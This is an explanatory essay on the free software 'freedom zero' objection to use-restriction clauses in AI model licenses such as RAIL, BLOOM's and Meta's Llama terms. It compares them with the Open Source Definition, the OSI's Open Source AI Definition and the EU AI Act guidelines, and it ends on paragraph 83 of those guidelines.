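# The freedom zero objection to use restrictions in AI licenses

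## What are freedom zero, the open source criteria and RAIL licenses?

People who raise the freedom zero objection argue that an AI model whose license forbids certain uses is neither free software nor open source, because both require permission to use a program for any purpose. They also argue that whoever releases a model should not have the power to decide what other people do with it.

The disputed licenses cover open-weight models, which are models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine their behavior) can be downloaded by anyone. A use restriction is a license term that forbids using the model for stated purposes. Some developers take their use restrictions from the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a family of licenses written to include them, and others write their own. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) lists Meta's Llama models,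 the Gemma models and many of DeepSeek's models among those with use restrictions.

Richard Stallman made this argument about ordinary software before any of these models existed, in his 2012 essay *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF), the nonprofit that maintains the definition of free software. In April 2026 the FSF's licensing manager applied the argument to RAIL by name and called the licenses nonfree and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

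In his essay, Stallman writes of attempts to control users through license terms, "It is worse than ineffective; it is wrong too." The claims that such restrictions are ineffective and that they are wrong are separate from each other and from the point about definitions. A license might fail the definition of free software and still be a good idea, and a restriction might be wrong even though everyone obeys it.

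### The four freedoms

The FSF's definition appears in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* (GNU is the free operating system that Stallman set out to build). A program is free software if its users have four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it, which requires the source code.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
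- Freedom 3: to distribute copies of their modified versions.

The numbering starts at zero for historical reasons. Around 1990 the list had three freedoms, numbered 1 to 3. Its writers then realized that they needed to state the freedom to run the program explicitly. They considered it more basic than the others, so they put it first and called it 0 to avoid renumbering the rest.

Freedom zero lets any person or organization run a program on any computer and for any purpose, without having to communicate with the developer about it. Only the user's purpose matters, so someone who passes a copy along may run it for their own purposes but may not impose them on the next person. The permission covers commercial use, and the definition counts a license that excludes such use as nonfree.

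Two limits on freedom zero matter for AI. First, it protects users from being forbidden or stopped from running a program, but it does not govern what the program can do. Code that arbitrarily rejects certain inputs does not violate it, because users who have the other freedoms can remove that code. Stallman also leaves developers free to choose which features to write. By the same reasoning, a developer could train a model to refuse some requests without violating freedom zero, provided that users may retrain it, but a license clause forbidding those requests would violate it. Second, freedom zero does not exempt anyone from the law. Stallman gives the example of a person who commits fraud with free software and faces prosecution whatever the license says.

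The FSF accepts some license conditions and recommends one of them, copyleft, which requires modified versions to carry the same freedoms as the original when they are distributed. Copyleft binds people who distribute the program and stops them from taking freedoms away from the recipients. It does not limit the purposes for which anyone may run the program.

### Criteria 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition

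Open source has its own definition, which began as a policy of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system that volunteers assembled entirely from free software. Debian's developers kept finding licenses described as free, but they had no agreed way to judge them. Bruce Perens, then the project's leader, drafted guidelines, the other developers debated them by email for a month, and the project ratified them on July 5, 1997 (Debian, 1997). Perens later removed the references to Debian to create the Open Source Definition (OSD). The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that Perens formed with the programmer Eric Raymond, maintains the definition and approves licenses under it.

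Two of the OSD's ten criteria bear on use restrictions, and both keep the wording of the Debian guidelines. Criterion 5 reads, "The license must not discriminate against any person or group of persons." Under criterion 6, no license may keep people from using the software in "a specific field of endeavor". The criterion gives bans on use in a business and in genetic research as examples of forbidden restrictions.

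*The Open Source Definition* (Perens, 1999) defends these two criteria with real and imagined cases. In the real case, for criterion 5, the University of California, Berkeley, had released an electronic design program under a license that barred the South African police from using it. Perens called the sentiment laudable in the time of apartheid. But apartheid had ended, and people who had acquired the program under that license were still bound by the ban and had to attach it to every version they derived. Perens concluded that open source licenses may not contain such provisions, however good the intent.

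Perens illustrated criterion 6 with the example that an abortion clinic and a group that campaigns against abortion must both be free to use the same software. He wrote that arguments like theirs "belong on the floor of Congress, not in software licenses," and added that some people find this lack of discrimination extremely offensive.

Elsewhere in the essay, Perens addresses the worry that someone will modify a program for criminal use. He says that criminal law already covers this, and that it is a misunderstanding to think a license must spell out "don't use this software to commit a crime."

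The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives more practical reasons. Criterion 5 exists because open source benefits from the widest possible range of contributors. Criterion 6 is mainly meant to prevent "license traps" that would keep commercial users out. That reason is narrower than the criterion itself, which protects every field of endeavor, commercial or not. Under the annotations, a license may warn users about laws that restrict software exports and remind them to obey those laws, but it may not include the restrictions in its own terms.

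The two definitions contain nearly the same rule, but for different reasons. The FSF's argument is about who controls a user's computing. The argument in OSI's annotations is about what makes shared development work, and Perens adds a view about where political disputes should be settled.

### How a RAIL license works

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, a position paper from the RAIL Initiative, that AI researchers and developers proposed licenses with use restrictions in 2018. The RAIL authors call a use restriction a "behavioral-use clause." The initiative, a volunteer group, dates from 2019. Its first licenses covered source code and finished software, and the source code license is dated February 12, 2019.

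McDuff and colleagues write that most research teams can't afford a custom legal agreement, so they either release their work with no restrictions or keep it to themselves. The licenses were supposed to ease this choice. The paper also argues that legislation lags behind the technology and that developers know the weak points of their own models. Its example is a translation model with a high error rate, which may be fine for recreation but dangerous for medical or legal documents.

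The license for BLOOM brought the idea to large models. BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters from BigScience, an open research collaboration. The license is dated May 19, 2022 (BigScience, 2022).

The BigScience license begins by allowing anyone to reproduce, sublicense and distribute the model and versions derived from it, worldwide, forever and without paying. It also grants a patent license, which ends for anyone who sues over patents in the model. These terms resemble Apache 2.0, a widely used open source license that permits almost anything as long as notices stay in place. According to the preamble, BigScience started from Apache's conditions and modified them.

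The modification is mostly in paragraph 5 and an attachment. Paragraph 5 forbids using the model, or anything derived from it, for the purposes in Attachment A, which has 13 entries. Among them are:

- any use that violates an applicable law or regulation;
- generating or spreading text without disclosing that a machine generated it;
- "To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation";
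- generating information for law enforcement, the administration of justice, immigration or asylum processes, such as predictions that a person will commit a crime.

These restrictions differ in kind. The first covers only what some law already prohibits. The medical restriction rules out work that may be legal, and it has no exception for a hospital that has tested the model and found it reliable, so the hospital has to ask for permission. The RAIL Initiative, in its FAQ, tells users who have fixed a model's limitation to contact the licensor, who may then relicense the model to them for the forbidden use. Under the FSF's definition, users of free software can't be required to contact the licensor in this way.

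Finally, the restrictions also bind later recipients. Anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative must include the restrictions, as an enforceable provision, in whatever agreement governs the next recipient's use, and must require all of their own users to comply. "Distribution" includes offering the model as a hosted service. "Derivatives" include fine-tuned versions and separate models trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly.

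The RAIL Initiative illustrates this with a company that fine-tunes a model into a commercial chatbot. The company may sell the chatbot under its own commercial license, but that license and any downstream license must contain the original restrictions. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, describes the effect as decentralized control, in which each distributor becomes a licensor who can enforce the restrictions but has no duty to.

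The RAIL Initiative compares this to copyleft. The comparison is fair as far as the legal mechanism goes, since both attach a condition that binds every later distributor. But copyleft prevents those distributors from adding restrictions on the four freedoms, while a RAIL license prevents them from removing restrictions on use. A closer precedent is the Berkeley license in Perens's essay, whose ban on use by the South African police also passed into every derived version.

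The use restrictions in BLOOM's license do not apply to the accompanying source code, and the license does not cover the training data at all, so the freedom zero objection to BLOOM concerns its weights. Users also disliked a term outside the attachment, paragraph 7, which asks them to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. BigScience wanted this for emergencies, in case a version failed badly. Some users read it as an obligation to pay for every update, even a worse one, and a later variant, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped it.

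### What the names mean

Muñoz Ferrandis recalls that after BLOOM's release, the group noticed several recent Meta releases whose licenses also looked like forms of RAIL. In August 2022 the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* set out a naming scheme to classify the licenses. Under this scheme, a license is a RAIL license if it contains use restrictions and requires downstream users to pass on at least the same ones. A RAIL license can therefore be proprietary or allow research only.

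The prefix "Open" means that a RAIL license offers the material free of charge and lets recipients relicense it, and anything they derive from it, on terms of their choosing, as long as they keep the use restrictions. Letters at the end show what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application or service, M for a model and S for source code. OpenRAIL-M is an open-access license that restricts the use of a model, and a RAIL-MS license restricts the use of both a model and its source code.

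BigScience soon adapted BLOOM's license into a general version, OpenRAIL-M, that anyone could use for their own model. A further adaptation, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, was released with the image generator Stable Diffusion and omitted two of the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues use "responsible AI licenses" more loosely to mean any license with use restrictions, including Llama 2's.

The RAIL Initiative calls OpenRAIL licenses "open" because they allow reuse, adaptation and sale outside the forbidden uses. It says they do not meet OSI's definition of open source because of their use restrictions.

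### Copies and hosted services

Freedom zero concerns copies of software that people run themselves, but most people use AI through chatbots that run on a company's servers. Companies also forbid some uses of these services, usually by listing them in an acceptable use policy that the terms of service incorporate by reference. McDuff and colleagues cite OpenAI's ban, as of early 2024, on generating content for electoral campaigns. The ban looks much like an entry in Attachment A, but Stallman's complaint about such services is different from his objection to use restrictions in licenses.

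Stallman's *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* uses the term "service as a software substitute" (SaaSS) for using someone else's server to do a job that a person could in principle do by running their own copy of a program. The test is whether you could do the job entirely on your own machines if you had all the software, data and computing power you wanted. If so, the computing is yours, and handing it to a server gives the operator power over it. An online translator is SaaSS because you could translate the text on your own machines, whereas buying from a shop isn't, because the shop has to be involved.

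Users of such a service cannot inspect or change the program that does their computing, but the operator can change it at any time. Stallman avoids calling a service "free" or "proprietary" because those words describe programs. On this view, a chatbot service is SaaSS whether or not its operator forbids any uses.

In August 2023, someone asked on a GNU mailing list how the FSF would view language models, and whether their weights are mere data or more like a compiled program. Stallman replied tentatively that the exact category is not crucial, and that weights should be under a free license because they are part of what controls the system's behavior. In the examples he had heard of, none were. Either the weights were secret and people could use the model only on a server, which is service as a software substitute (SaaSS), or the developer had released them under a license that restricts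 freedom zero.

Some models fit neither case. When McDuff and colleagues surveyed the model-sharing site Hugging Face in January 2024, the most common license was Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions. Both complaints can also arise over a single model. If a company offers BLOOM as a hosted chatbot, BigScience's license restricts what the company may do with its copy and requires it to impose the same restrictions on its customers. The company has a freedom zero complaint against BigScience. Its customers have no copy to run, and putting the weights under a free license would not give them control over the company's server.

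## Do use restrictions break the definitions, and are they wrong?

Meta's Llama licenses are a good place to start, because they mix limits on what people may do with a model and limits on who may have it. Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, marked up the license of July 2024 against the one from April, which makes it easy to see what Meta kept and what it dropped. Four of Llama's terms and two kinds of RAIL clause compare with the definitions like this:

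| Clause | What it breaks | Is the answer arguable? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama: companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Criterion 5, freedom zero | No |
| Llama: users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy | Criterion 6, freedom zero | No |
| Llama 4: people and companies based in the EU get no rights to multimodal models | Criterion 5, freedom zero | No |
| Llama 3: no using the model or its output to improve other language models (dropped in 3.1) | Criterion 6, freedom zero | No |
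| RAIL: no use for a stated lawful purpose, such as medical advice | Criterion 6, freedom zero | No |
| RAIL and Llama: no use that breaks applicable law | Probably criterion 6 and freedom zero | Yes |

The user threshold and the EU exclusion are not strictly use restrictions, because they depend on who the user is. Meta applies the threshold once, based on a company's users in the month before the model's release. A company that already had more than 700 million users has no rights unless Meta grants it a license, which Meta may refuse at its "sole discretion," while a company that passes 700 million later keeps its rights. In effect, the clause singles out a fixed group of large companies without naming them. Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source* quotes Stephen O'Grady, a co-founder of the research firm RedMonk: "Imagine if Linux was open source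 unless you worked at Facebook."

The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* (2025) describes the EU exclusion as shutting out anyone in the EU, without explanation. The Llama 4 wording that someone posted on the Open Source Initiative's forum is a bit narrower. It applies only to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and to individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their main place of business there, but it still discriminates against a group of persons.

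The Llama 3 license banned using the model or its output to improve other language models. People run a language model to get output, so a ban on using the output for some purpose is a ban on running the model for that purpose. The Llama 3.1 license lets developers train other models on Llama's output, but if they distribute the result, its name must begin with "Llama." This is a condition on distribution and doesn't forbid any purpose.

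Llama 2's acceptable use policy is the plainest case. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* (2023) points out that it restricted work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, some of which might benefit society. OSI rejects all such limits on the grounds that nobody can foresee what people will do with a technology. Its example is the Linux kernel, which ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets.

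RAIL clauses can be much narrower than Meta's and still break the definitions. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) gives sample clauses based on the published weaknesses of real models. The clause for a weather model trained on data for the northeastern United States forbids using it to forecast anywhere else. Forecasting rain in Texas is lawful, so a license that forbids it restricts a field of endeavor. The paper offers its clauses as illustrations and doesn't argue for any particular one.

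### A clause that only restates the law

In its 2023 statement, OSI objected to license clauses that require users to obey the law, even though users who must obey it anyway seem to lose nothing by promising a licensor that they will. OSI asked what happens if laws in different places are inconsistent, or if a law is unjust.

The worry about inconsistent laws is weaker where a license mentions only "applicable" laws, as Llama's and BLOOM's do, since those laws already bind the user. But the clause adds a second penalty for breaking them. Meta may terminate the Llama 3.1 license of anyone who breaches it, and that person must then delete the model. Someone who defies an unjust censorship law could therefore face prosecution and lose the right to use Llama.

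OSI has faced criticism for being too lenient on use restrictions. Because of export controls, an early Apple license made users declare that they were not located in, or nationals of, certain countries. In Linux Today's *the apsl and export controls*, a critic argued that this broke criterion 5 and asked OSI to reconsider its decision on the license. OSI's annotations now let a license remind users of export rules but not incorporate them. The GNU Project's definition of free software also bars licenses from making export rules a condition of use, so that one country's rules do not reach people outside it. Neither text quite settles whether a license may require a general promise to obey applicable law, which falls somewhere between a reminder and an incorporated rule.

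### Bans on AI training

Some critics of AI would like licenses that forbid training AI models on a program's code. Criterion 6 rules these out too, because training a model is a field of endeavor. In a discussion at LWN (2026), a Linux news site, one reader argued that such a ban would also break freedom 1, because feeding code to a model seems to be a way of studying the code. Another left open whether someone could draft a narrower ban that satisfied all four freedoms.

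### The verdicts on Llama

OSI published its 2023 statement because Meta was calling Llama 2 open source. It asked Meta to correct this, but Meta kept using the term. In January 2025 the FSF reviewed the Llama 3.1 license and told people not to use it, or any software released under it, according to Slashdot's *FSF* (2025). In its 2025 statement, OSI agreed with the FSF and said the license fails freedom zero, criterion 5 and criterion 6. OSI added that it did not need its new Open Source AI Definition to reach this conclusion.

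The FSF also objected to the license on moral grounds. It said the license claims to give licensors powers that only democratically elected governments should exercise, through lawmaking. This objection doesn't depend on definitions, so it would stand even if Meta stopped calling Llama open source.

RAIL licenses raise hardly any dispute about definitions. The RAIL Initiative says in its own FAQ that its licenses conflict with criterion 6. It also warns developers considering a switch from a permissive license that their users will no longer be able to release derivatives as open source.

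### Stallman's argument

Someone could accept all of this and still think that a ban on automated medical advice is a good idea. Stallman argues in his 2012 essay that developers should not impose such bans. The essay doesn't number its steps, but the argument is roughly this:

1. People disagree about which uses of software are ethical.
2. If free software accepted use restrictions, developers would add many different ones, and nobody could rely on the result.
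3. Developers should not have power over what people do with a generally useful tool.
4. The law is the place to prohibit harmful acts.
5. So a license must not limit the purposes for which people run a program.

Stallman illustrates how people disagree about legitimate uses with four activities that someone might want a license to forbid: causing pain to animals with a spinal column (a proposal from the animal rights group PETA), drawing Mohammad, experimenting on embryonic stem cells, and copying music without authorization. He considers all four legitimate and expects some readers to disagree. Contractor and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same disagreement, arguing that licenses can "democratize the definition of responsible use" by letting each developer write terms that reflect their own view. But this gives a say to developers, and perhaps to the people who supplied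 the data, whom Contractor and colleagues would like to see vote on license terms. Users can only accept the terms or go without, and Contractor and colleagues concede that licenses may entrench existing power for this reason.

Stallman predicts that use restrictions would multiply. An operating system has hundreds of components, and users would have to check the license of each one before starting a task. He thinks they would give up and use proprietary systems. McDuff and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in AI. They sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 kinds. Almost all the licenses forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, while only some restrict military or medical uses. A project that combines parts under several such licenses will probably have to follow the strictest set. McDuff and colleagues want standard clauses for this reason. If developers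 adopted them, much of this objection would go away, but the objection to developers' power would remain.

For that objection, Stallman compares software to a pen. People can write horrible things with a pen, including orders to torture a dissident, but the seller must not control what they write. The FSF applies this to good causes too. boringcactus (2021), in *Not "Any Purpose"*, quotes its rejection of the Anti-Capitalist Software License, which grants rights only to some kinds of organizations. Such a restriction, the FSF wrote, "in the name of any cause whatsoever, imposes too much power over users." (boringcactus, who dislikes the free software movement's politics, took this as a recommendation.)

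Contractor and colleagues give reasons to think that an AI model is unlike a pen. Developers cannot test a model as thoroughly as ordinary software, because its behavior depends on its training data. The same architecture can also recognize faces, find cancer in mammograms or pick out people from an unmanned vehicle. Developers may therefore foresee harm in uses very different from the one they intended, and the paper argues that they can legitimately want to prevent it.

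That is a good argument for telling users about a model's weaknesses but a weaker one for forbidding the use, because a hospital that reads the warning can test the model on its own patients and may end up knowing more than the developer.

Stallman's position is harder to defend when a program affects people other than its user. *Against Software Tyranny*, by FSFLA, the FSF's Latin American sister organization, quotes a GNU Project essay that distinguishes freedom, the ability to make decisions that mainly affect yourself, from power, the ability to make decisions that affect others more than you. By that standard, a police department that runs a crime prediction model is exercising power over the people it investigates, and freedom zero protects its choice to do so. Stallman can answer that the law should restrain the police, but his defense then depends heavily on the claim that prohibitions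 belong in law.

### When the law lags behind

Contractor and colleagues reply that the law often comes late. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook in December 2020 over conduct that included buying Instagram in 2012. They see licenses as an immediately available complement to legislation. McDuff and colleagues agree that governments are best equipped for the long term and say that licenses can fill the gap in the meantime. They also want developers to be able to set limits where they find regulation too weak. This is a bolder claim, because the developer would be overruling a legislature that may have decided to leave the matter alone.

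A restriction meant to fill a gap should end when the gap does. The BigScience license runs forever, and its list of forbidden uses has no end date. The Berkeley license that Perens criticized had the same fault, because its ban on use by the South African police remained after apartheid ended.

Some officials, though, do not see these licenses as an intrusion on government. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, PEReN, a French government center that supports digital regulation, prefers very open models whose license forbids unethical use. This suggests that private restrictions and democratic lawmaking can coexist, but it doesn't refute the FSF, since a preference is not a law and nobody voted on the wording of the licenses.

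### Release with restrictions or no release

Another argument for use restrictions starts from the choice that McDuff and colleagues describe, between unrestricted release and none. If a worried team would otherwise keep its model private, a RAIL license gives users more than they would have had, whether or not the law is slow. Contractor and colleagues point to OpenAI, which at first withheld the full GPT-2 model over fears of misuse and then offered GPT-3 only through its own servers.

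There is little evidence that the licenses change such decisions. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers, all of whom had already released something under a license with use restrictions. The interviewees described a tension between openness and worry about misuse, but none of the nine listed questions was about whether they would otherwise have withheld their work. Many developers choose to release without use restrictions. In January 2024, for example, 38.1% of the licensed model repositories on Hugging Face used Apache licenses and 24.0% used RAIL licenses. Even where the argument works, it shows only that a restricted release is better than none. Stallman could accept that and still say the developer should have left out the restrictions.

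### Meta's exception for the US military

Llama 2's terms banned military uses, as McDuff and colleagues' comparison of licenses shows. In November 2024 Meta allowed US government agencies working on defense and national security, and their contractors, to use Llama for military purposes. It made the same exception for the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

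Stallman is not a pacifist, and his essay opposes "no military use" clauses, so he would object to Meta choosing which militaries could have the model, not to military use itself. A ban on all military use breaks criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition. Lifting the ban for some governments and not others makes it depend on who the user is, so it breaks criterion 5 too.

Meta's decision has a precedent in ordinary software. The programmer Douglas Crockford released some tools under a license with the line "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Nobody knows what the line forbids. *Copyleft licenses are not “restrictive”* (DeVault, 2024) recounts that IBM asked for an exception and got one. In both cases, a large organization asked and the licensor decided.

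Supporters of use restrictions can reply that exceptions are sensible. A rule that suits most users may not suit all, and a RAIL licensor can also grant a separate license on request. Legislatures grant exemptions too, though legislators have to face voters afterwards. Meta's exception is strong evidence that a licensor has real power over users and can use it selectively. It is weaker evidence against a restriction that a licensor applies to everyone.

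### The FSF's two complaints about RAIL

The freedom zero objection is one of two easily confused complaints in the FSF's April 2026 post on RAIL. The summary reproduced in *RAIL* (wxie, 2026) describes any license that denies users their freedom as "by definition nonfree and unethical." Such a license is nonfree by definition, but calling it unethical requires the further premise that denying this freedom is wrong, which RAIL's supporters dispute. The FSF's reason for that premise is that a restriction can also stop people from using a program for the common good.

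The other complaint is that RAIL licenses do not secure what users need to control their own computing. As Slashdot quotes the post, the licenses don't require anyone to provide the complete training inputs, the training configuration, the trained model or the source code. This is true, but it has nothing to do with use restrictions. Apache 2.0 doesn't require anyone to publish source code or training data either, and the FSF accepts it as a free software license. BigScience could resolve the freedom zero objection by deleting its list of forbidden uses, or the complaint about training inputs by publishing everything, without resolving the other.

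The demand for training data is part of a wider FSF position on machine learning. *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a post on OSI's forum, explains that the FSF does not count a model as free if its training data is nonfree, and that it disagrees with OSI on this.

### Does copyleft restrict users too?

Several commenters on the Slashdot story accused the FSF of inconsistency. They said the GNU General Public License (GPL), the FSF's main copyleft license, has a long list of conditions and also exists to stop behavior that its authors consider harmful.

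DeVault answers by distinguishing obligations from restrictions. Copyleft obliges distributors to pass on the source code, but it doesn't rule out any use, not even, DeVault notes, in a nuclear weapons program. A clinic that runs a GPL program on its own computers and never distributes it has no obligations under the license, whatever it uses the program for, but a clinic that privately runs BLOOM to give medical advice breaches BLOOM's license as soon as it advises a patient.

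The Affero GPL, a GPL variant for software on servers, requires anyone who modifies a covered program and lets others use it over a network to offer them the source code, even without distributing copies. So "conditions on distribution" is slightly too narrow a description of copyleft. But the Affero GPL still allows use for any purpose, as freedom zero requires.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that copyleft is morally neutral. In *Heather Meeker on “Ethos Licensing”*, a reply to a skeptic of ethical licenses, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2019) wrote that "free and open is ethos licensing, too." The FSF and BigScience both use copyright to make people behave in ways they think right. The programmer Matthew Garrett (mjg59, 2019) pointed out that copyleft stops your neighbor from denying others the freedom to share your code, but not from using the code to deny them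 freedoms that have nothing to do with software.

DeVault defends copyleft by arguing that freedom comes from obligations on whoever holds power, which for DeVault is the company that keeps its source code secret and dictates terms to users. A supporter of RAIL could make the same argument about the police department with the crime prediction model, where the user holds the power and the people who need protection never see the license.

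## How did the 2024 Open Source AI Definition and EU guidance treat use restrictions?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) heard the case for use restrictions before it wrote its definition of open source AI. It began asking in 2022 whether rules made for programs would suit models, and that October two RAIL authors, Danish Contractor and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, spoke on its panels. *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* describes a September 2023 webinar on that question, where Contractor and another RAIL author, Daniel McDuff, appeared with the lawyer Luis Villa and Jenny Lee. In the announcement, OSI asked whether the existing definition was adequate for AI and whether use restrictions would conflict with any future one.

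OSI's summary includes an unattributed view that nobody should dilute the term "open source," and that models with use restrictions need another name, such as "responsible source." The proposal is modest, since developers could still restrict use and would only need to call the result something else. The RAIL Initiative had already conceded most of this by saying that OpenRAIL licenses do not meet OSI's definition.

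### How OSI arrived at "for any purpose"

OSI settled the wording of four freedoms for AI in October and November 2023, at workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa where participants drafted and edited them. The first was the freedom to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission." The permission clause rules out the RAIL Initiative's arrangement, in which users who have fixed a model's weakness ask the licensor for a separate license.

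According to the Open Source Initiative's report on the process, these workshops aimed to carry the FSF's four freedoms over to AI. So OSI had more or less assumed that the definition would include unrestricted use, and the participants were asking what that should mean for AI.

The workshops were also the least transparent part of the process. OSI did not ask participants to make their names and affiliations public, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them favored use restrictions. People who could not attend in person complained that OSI had excluded them. OSI fixed both problems in later phases, but the wording of the four freedoms never changed. Supporters of RAIL could still object later, because OSI put its drafts up for public comment and Contractor joined the group that studied BLOOM in early 2024.

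In draft 0.0.5, the Open Source Initiative listed ethical, trustworthy and responsible AI under "Out of scope issues." It supported efforts to discuss responsible use, including through government regulation, but as "a separate conversation." Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* still takes this position and adds that the definition puts up no barriers to responsible development. That is true for developers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests or who publish its weaknesses, but not for those who want to forbid dangerous uses in the license, because the definition requires permission for any purpose.

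### Why the definition says "terms" and not "licenses"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition on October 28, 2024. The definition kept the workshops' wording and credited the FSF's definition of free software in a footnote. OSI applies the four freedoms to the parts of a system as well as to the whole, so a developer can't restrict the weights and leave the code unrestricted, as BigScience did with BLOOM, and still meet the definition. Copyleft is the only license condition the definition expressly allows.

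The definition requires developers to release code under "OSI-approved licenses" but weights under "OSI-approved terms." The difference in wording looked like a loophole, and the FAQ addresses whether OSI meant to allow restrictions on models.

OSI says it chose "terms" because a license might not be the right legal tool for weights. A copyright license permits things that copyright would otherwise prevent, and nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, the weights may be free already, or some other legal instrument may be needed to free them. OSI wants an explicit assurance in either case, and "terms" is broad enough to cover whatever form it takes. But to get OSI's approval, the terms must guarantee the freedom to use, study, modify and share the weights, so a ban on using them for medical advice would fail whether it appeared in a license or in other terms.

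### Which systems passed

Between May and July 2024, volunteers tested drafts of the definition on 13 AI systems whose developers called them open. OSI published these results:

| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, T5, Amber, CrystalCoder |
| Would pass with a different license | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Did not pass | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

OSI's report says that the models in the middle row "would pass," while its FAQ says they "would probably pass." The FAQ's wording is safer because most volunteers could not find enough documentation to finish their reviews. Three of the 13 systems (Arctic, OpenCV and Viking) have no published result, and StarCoder2 has a result although it isn't on the report's list of systems reviewed. LLM360, the developer of Amber and CrystalCoder, certified its own models. OSI says that none of the results are certifications and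 that it will keep approving legal documents, not individual systems.

Even so, the results help to distinguish use restrictions from other reasons for failing. Llama 2 lacked required components, so it would have failed even if Meta had removed every restriction from its license. BLOOM apparently needed only a new license to pass. One of BLOOM's two reviewers was Contractor, who had helped to make the case for RAIL licenses.

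### The fight was about training data

The definition drew fierce criticism in 2024, but little of it concerned use restrictions. Of the divergent opinions OSI lists in its report, six concern training data and reproducibility, two concern how OSI ran the process, and none is an objection to unrestricted use. OSI compiled the list itself, but its best-known critics in the free software movement were also arguing about data.

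The definition requires detailed information about the training data but lets developers withhold data that they cannot legally share, such as medical records. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, argued that the public cannot reproduce a system without its data. Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, Kühn wanted the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to withdraw the definition and reissue it as recommendations. The Free Software Foundation, which also insists on training data, told the FOSDEM conference in 2025 that it was still working on its own criteria for machine learning. Jordan Maris, who works on EU policy for OSI, replied to such critics on OSI's forum that if it had waited a decade, one or two large companies would have defined open source AI instead.

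The FSF's position on data complicates its position on RAIL. In October 2024 it said that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold personal medical data. It would call the resulting application nonfree, but using it "could be ethically excusable," according to a passage quoted in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*. So the FSF accepts that something nonfree isn't always unethical, although it described RAIL licenses as both by definition. It could answer that withholding the records protects third parties, the patients, whereas a use restriction merely gives the developer power over users. But supporters of RAIL also say that they are protecting third parties, such as people whom a police department investigates with a crime prediction model. The FSF would need to explain why protecting patients can excuse a nonfree release but protecting these people can't.

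The FSF agrees with OSI on how the definition should treat use. When someone at FOSDEM asked whether the FSF's criteria would account for environmental damage, the speaker said almost certainly not, because with any added limitation, even one that would benefit the world, "we can't call it free anymore."

OSI planned to consider changes to the text every quarter. It has not replaced version 1.0, which is still the version on its website.

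### What the EU offers open source models

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. It lifts some of those duties for models under a "free and open-source licence," so what counts as open source has legal consequences. The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), updated in July 2025, points out that the Act never defines "open-source." This left the European Commission, which enforces these duties, some room to interpret the term.

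A provider that qualifies is excused from three duties:

- keeping technical documentation for regulators;
- writing documentation for companies that build the model into their own products;
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

An exempt developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its model's training content. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developers of the largest models therefore gain nothing under these rules from an open source license. For other developers, the benefit is mostly less paperwork, and a company with a large legal department may prefer to do the paperwork and keep its restrictions.

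OSI had already dealt with use restrictions in another EU document, the voluntary Code of Practice, which helps providers show they comply with the Act. Early drafts required acceptable use policies. According to OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules*, OSI objected under criterion 6 because developers would have had to choose between following the code and being open source. The third draft, published in March 2025, made the policies optional. Maris added on the forum that such policies make sense for AI offered as a service but not for a model that people run on their own machines.

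The following month, 31 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to rule that models with restrictions like Llama's are not open source under the Act. Their letter, posted on OSI's website as *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), says that Parliament meant to exempt systems "without restrictions on user or use case." That phrase does not appear in the Act, which requires a license that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution." The letter also complained that Meta banned the use of Llama to train other AI systems, but Meta had already relaxed that ban with Llama 3.1.

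### Paragraphs 80 and 84

The European Commission addressed use restrictions in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). Paragraph 80 sounds like freedom zero, since the license must guarantee that the provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model. The only restrictions allowed are those that ensure attribution and distribution under the same or comparable terms, which leaves room for copyleft.

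Paragraph 83 gives examples of terms that disqualify a license, including those that restrict use to research or noncommercial purposes, require companies above a certain number of users to get an additional license, or require a separate commercial license for specific uses.

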